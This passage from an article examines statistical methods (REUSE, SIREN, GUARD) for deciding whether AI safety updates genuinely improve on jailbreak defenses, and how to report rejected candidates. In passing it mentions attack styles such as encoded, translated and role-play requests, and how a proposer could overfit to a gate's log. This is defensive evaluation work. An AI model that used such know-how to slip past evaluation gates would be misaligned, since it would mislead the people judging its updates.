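Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of any false promotion in the whole run, and $K$ is the number of candidates per round. Dividing by $t(t+1)$ spreads $\alpha$ over the rounds, and dividing by $(p+1)(p+2)$ spreads it over the possible promotion counts, so the shares never sum to more than $\alpha$. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $p$ promotions among the earlier rounds. Each earlier promotion adds a factor of $K$ to account for which candidate won, and one more factor of $K$ accounts for the candidates in the current round.

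With $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=8$, the budget in round 1 is

$$\delta_{1,0}=\frac{0.05\times\frac12\times\frac12}{8}\approx0.0016.$$

By round 20, after three promotions, there are 969 ways to place the promotions and $8^3=512$ ways to choose the winners. With eight current candidates, the gate has to cover almost four million possible comparisons:

$$\delta_{20,3}=\frac{0.05\times\frac{1}{420}\times\frac{1}{20}}{969\times8^4}\approx1.5\times10^{-12}.$$

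By default, half of this budget goes to the sign test and the other half to a lower estimate of how large the improvement is. A candidate therefore needs a p-value of at most $7.5\times10^{-13}$. Suppose it disagrees with the current version on 40 of 400 items and wins all 40. Its p-value is $2^{-40}$, or $9.1\times10^{-13}$, so the gate rejects it despite a measured gain of 10 percentage points. It would pass with 41 wins and no losses. In round 1, 11 wins and no losses would have been enough.

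### The loss of power

A strict gate rejects many genuine improvements. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect:

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test items and $d$ is the share on which the two versions disagree. With 2,000 items and 10% disagreement, a candidate needs a true gain of about 2.7 points in round 1 and 5.3 points in round 20 after three promotions. Halving either figure takes four times as many items. This is a serious limitation for safety teams, whose updates often bring smaller gains and who may have only a few hundred confirmed examples of a new attack.

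Teams can avoid much of this loss by choosing candidates on development data first. If a team submits only the best of its eight candidates to the evaluation set, $K$ becomes 1, and in round 20, after three promotions, 29 wins and no losses would be enough instead of 41. Rounds in which the team doesn't query the evaluation set need not count toward $t$. On its fourth query, after three promotions, a team that always submits one candidate needs only 14 wins and no losses.

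Sun and colleagues' experiment relied on such screening. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest types from map data. The researchers made 30 runs of 200 rounds with each size of evaluation set. They used 50,000 other examples to measure the true effect of each promotion. The table compares four gates.

| Gate | False promotions, 2,000 items | True final gain, 2,000 items | False promotions, 10,000 items | True final gain, 10,000 items |
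|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the largest positive gain | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
| Divide the 5% among all 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

The gate that promoted the candidate with the largest gain made many false promotions yet reached about the same final performance as REUSE. Most of these promotions did little damage, and later improvements made up for the losses. The worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. A safety team has more reason to avoid false promotions, because each deployment can create new weaknesses or refusals that do not show up in an average score, and each false promotion inflates the number of improvements the team can report.

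The experiment is weaker evidence for the most distinctive part of REUSE. The ordinary correction in the third row does not account for candidates being designed from earlier results, but it also produced no false promotions. Even the uncorrected 5% test produced only a few, probably because most proposals were clearly worse than the current version. The proof that adaptive design can defeat a gate describes a deliberate worst case, and this language model's proposals were far from that case.

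REUSE's final gains were similar to those of the simplest gate because of how REUSE searched as well as its better gate. REUSE built up changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted a draft only when it looked clearly better. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it queried the evaluation set about four times per run. A variant that queried the set in every round also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs. Four of REUSE's 30 main runs with 2,000 items gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than any run of a rival method, while the other 26 averaged 6.5.

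Sun and colleagues also checked whether the final test added anything to the screening. They shrank the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screen so that poor candidates would get through. In ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates and made 47 promotions, none of them false. The same process without the final test made six false promotions.

### Attackers change the distribution

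REUSE's guarantee assumes that the evaluation items are independent samples from one fixed distribution of tasks. Attackers violate this assumption when they change their requests in response to updates. Suppose a candidate wins because it blocks encoded requests, and attackers switch to translated ones after its release. The candidate was an improvement on the earlier traffic, but even with a correct p-value from the gate, it may bring no benefit on later traffic.

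The items may not be independent even before attackers respond. If 40 of the disagreements come from copies of one role-play template, winning all 40 shows little beyond the candidate's ability to block that template. Counting each attack campaign as one item would be safer but would reduce statistical power much further. In round 20 of the worked example, the candidate would have to win on 41 separate campaigns without a loss.

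An operator can instead collect a fresh evaluation set at regular intervals and restart the count. Suppose it does this each quarter and divides the yearly error allowance of 5% equally among the four sets. With eight candidates, a candidate in the first round on each set needs 13 wins and no losses, far fewer wins than it would need late in a long run on old data. Each result then applies to the attacks of its own quarter. The fresh set must also stay out of development, with no attack campaign split between the evaluation and development data, as in Persona Guardrail.

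A candidate could win every disagreement on attacks by blocking everything, so the operator also has to show, on separate legitimate requests, that over-refusal has not risen by more than a stated amount. This test needs its own share of the error budget. Sun and colleagues leave controlling such additional measures to future work.

### Correcting the score after the search

A gate that avoids false promotions still doesn't give an unbiased score for the final version. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, known as the winner's curse. Its method, SIREN, starts after the team has finished searching over prompts or programs and frozen a shortlist. It needs a separate pool of test items.

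SIREN splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses the scores on one half to weight the shortlisted candidates, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other half. The estimate is the mean of the ten weighted averages. To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the test items, which captures uncertainty in both the scores and the choice of weights.

The researchers tested this on mathematics exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with 11 language models and four search budgets. When a random search produced the candidates, the observed winner's score averaged 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate averaged 0.01 points below it. The winner's score and the reference value agreed in only 21 of 44 cases on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while SIREN's estimate agreed with the reference in 42.

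Only part of the 3.06-point gap is luck, because the reference value reflects SIREN's own weighting rule, which barely favors the best candidate in these tests. With two candidates that score 30% and 40%, the rule gives the better one a weight of only 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a winner can score above it simply by being better than the average candidate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with a difference in reporting rules.

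An operator that will deploy only one candidate can choose the winner on one half of the items and report its score on the other half. This simpler method removes the selection bias but leaves fewer items for each step. In the same mathematics tests, these scores averaged 1.48 points above SIREN's reference. Luck on the selection half does not raise the winner's score on the other half, so much of this remaining gap probably reflects a better candidate.

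SIREN estimates a final score after the team has chosen which updates to accept. REUSE is used earlier, to decide whether to accept each update, and it also gives a cautious lower bound on the total improvement. With 2,000 items, the better of its two bounds averaged 3.1 points when the true gain was 7.0. A team could use REUSE during development and then measure the final version on new data.

### What rejected candidates tell a reader

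These corrections require information that published results often leave out. Suppose the best of 20 candidates has an attack success rate of 15% on 500 attacks, and the developer reports only that rate. Without the other candidates' results, readers can't tell how much of its advantage is due to luck. If the others average about 18%, then 15% is close to what the luckiest of 20 equally good, independent candidates would score. If the others average about 24%, the best candidate is nearly five standard errors better, which luck is very unlikely to explain.

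The number of candidates is also not enough on its own, because 20 near-copies offer fewer chances for luck than 20 different designs. A useful record has six entries:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Every candidate scored, including informal trials | Gives $K$ for the bias bound and the error budget |
| Each candidate's attack success and over-refusal rates | Shows whether the winner stands out |
| How often candidates disagree on individual items | Shows how much of their luck was shared |
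| The reason for each rejection | Distinguishes weak candidates from ones with harmful side effects |
| Threats that no candidate stopped | Prevents an average over successful updates from hiding failures |
| Earlier uses of the evaluation set | Gives the round and promotion counts for the error budget |

Sangfor's one unclosed threat out of 15 is an example of the fifth entry.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, describe a system that keeps part of such a record automatically. GUARD improves general AI agents by editing their instructions, skills and memory, and it is not a safety defense. In each round, a model proposes several edits. The gate accepts the best one only if the average gain exceeds the losses on tasks that became worse:

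$$\bar S_{\text{new}}-\bar S_{\text{old}}>\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q^-}\left(S_{q,\text{old}}-S_{q,\text{new}}\right).$$

$S_q$ is the score on task $q$, $\bar S$ is the average over the task set $Q$, and $Q^-$ contains the tasks whose scores fell by more than a fixed amount.

When the gate rejects an edit, GUARD logs it. In most of the tests, the log entry contains the gate's measurements and an excerpt from the proposed rule. GUARD removes duplicates and shows recent entries to the model that proposes the next edits, so that the model doesn't repeat a rejected edit word for word. The model may still propose a version that applies only under certain conditions.

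One rejection shows why reports should give the reason for rejecting a candidate. After the agent met a new group of tool-use tasks, the best candidate raised the average score on 24 validation tasks by 6.25 points. But scores fell on four of those tasks, three of them from an earlier group, and these losses also came to 6.25 points. The gate kept the old version, whose accuracy on separate tests of the earlier group stayed at 70%. A rival method that rewrote its instructions without such a gate lost 20 points on those tests. If the report had given only average scores, the developers would have seemed to reject an improvement for no clear reason.

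In a test over 16 stages in five work areas, GUARD promoted 4 edits and rejected 12. Average accuracy was 65.8% for the unedited agent, 66.5% with GUARD and 56.1% when the system accepted the best edit at every stage. Most of the benefit came from rejecting harmful edits. Reporting only the four promotions would have suggested that the system reliably produces good edits.

The proposer reads GUARD's log, so the log is not a substitute for a sealed evaluation. It reveals details of the gate's tasks that REUSE would keep hidden, and later edits can overfit to them. Zhang, Kang and colleagues measure final performance on separate test tasks, which is the right precaution. They also derive a statistical bound on the gains but say it is too loose to certify improvements on benchmarks of this size.

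On a test set of 43 calendar tasks, GUARD scored 80.8%, against 74.5% for the best rival. According to a note to the results, this was the last of five configurations tested on the same tasks, with scores from 75.6% to 80.8% and an average of 77.1%. All five beat the best rival, which makes the direction of the result more credible, but their average lead was 2.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the last configuration. The configurations had different designs, so their average isn't an unbiased estimate of the final one's score, but it shows how much the lead depended on which configuration was chosen. Even for the last configuration, the difference from the best rival had a p-value of 0.11.

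### Cost, confidentiality and help to attackers

Developers have three reasonable objections to publishing such records. The first is the work involved. A gate already calculates the scores and applies the rejection rule, so software can save the result with little extra effort. In GUARD, updating the log needs no additional model calls. Informal experiments are harder to record, and asking engineers to write a report on each one would slow them down. A practical rule is to log every use of the evaluation set and let engineers work freely on development data.

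Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a rejected candidate may contain customer messages or trade secrets. A developer can keep the full log private but make later changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of each entry, which is a short code computed from the entry's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so nobody can remove a failed trial from the middle without detection. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can later check the log against the published hashes.

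An auditor can use a sealed log to verify that nobody changed the entries, but not that the developer entered every trial. To ensure that every trial is recorded, a separate server should hold the evaluation set and write an entry whenever someone submits a candidate. During development, the team should see only the gate's decisions, while the auditor keeps access to the scores. REUSE likewise stores its running estimate of total improvement for auditors and withholds it from the proposer.

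The third objection is that the log could help attackers, since a list of failed repairs shows which attacks still work. Reporting only summary counts avoids most of this risk. A developer might report that it scored 48 candidates in six rounds on one evaluation set, promoted 5 and still has two open threats. It might add that it rejected 30 candidates because the gain was too small, 9 because they blocked too many legitimate requests and 4 because they let older attacks through. An attacker learns little from these counts, but a reader can use them to judge the developer's evidence. If the fifth promotion came in round six, REUSE would have required a p-value of about $1.2\times10^{-10}$, which the reader can compare with the evidence reported.

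Open threats need the most care, because even a category such as "attacks in a rare language" could help an attacker find the technique if it contains only one entry. The developer can publish the number of open threats immediately, give the details to an auditor or to affected customers, and describe the technique publicly once a repair works. If no repair succeeds, a fixed date for reviewing the secrecy would keep the details from staying hidden indefinitely.
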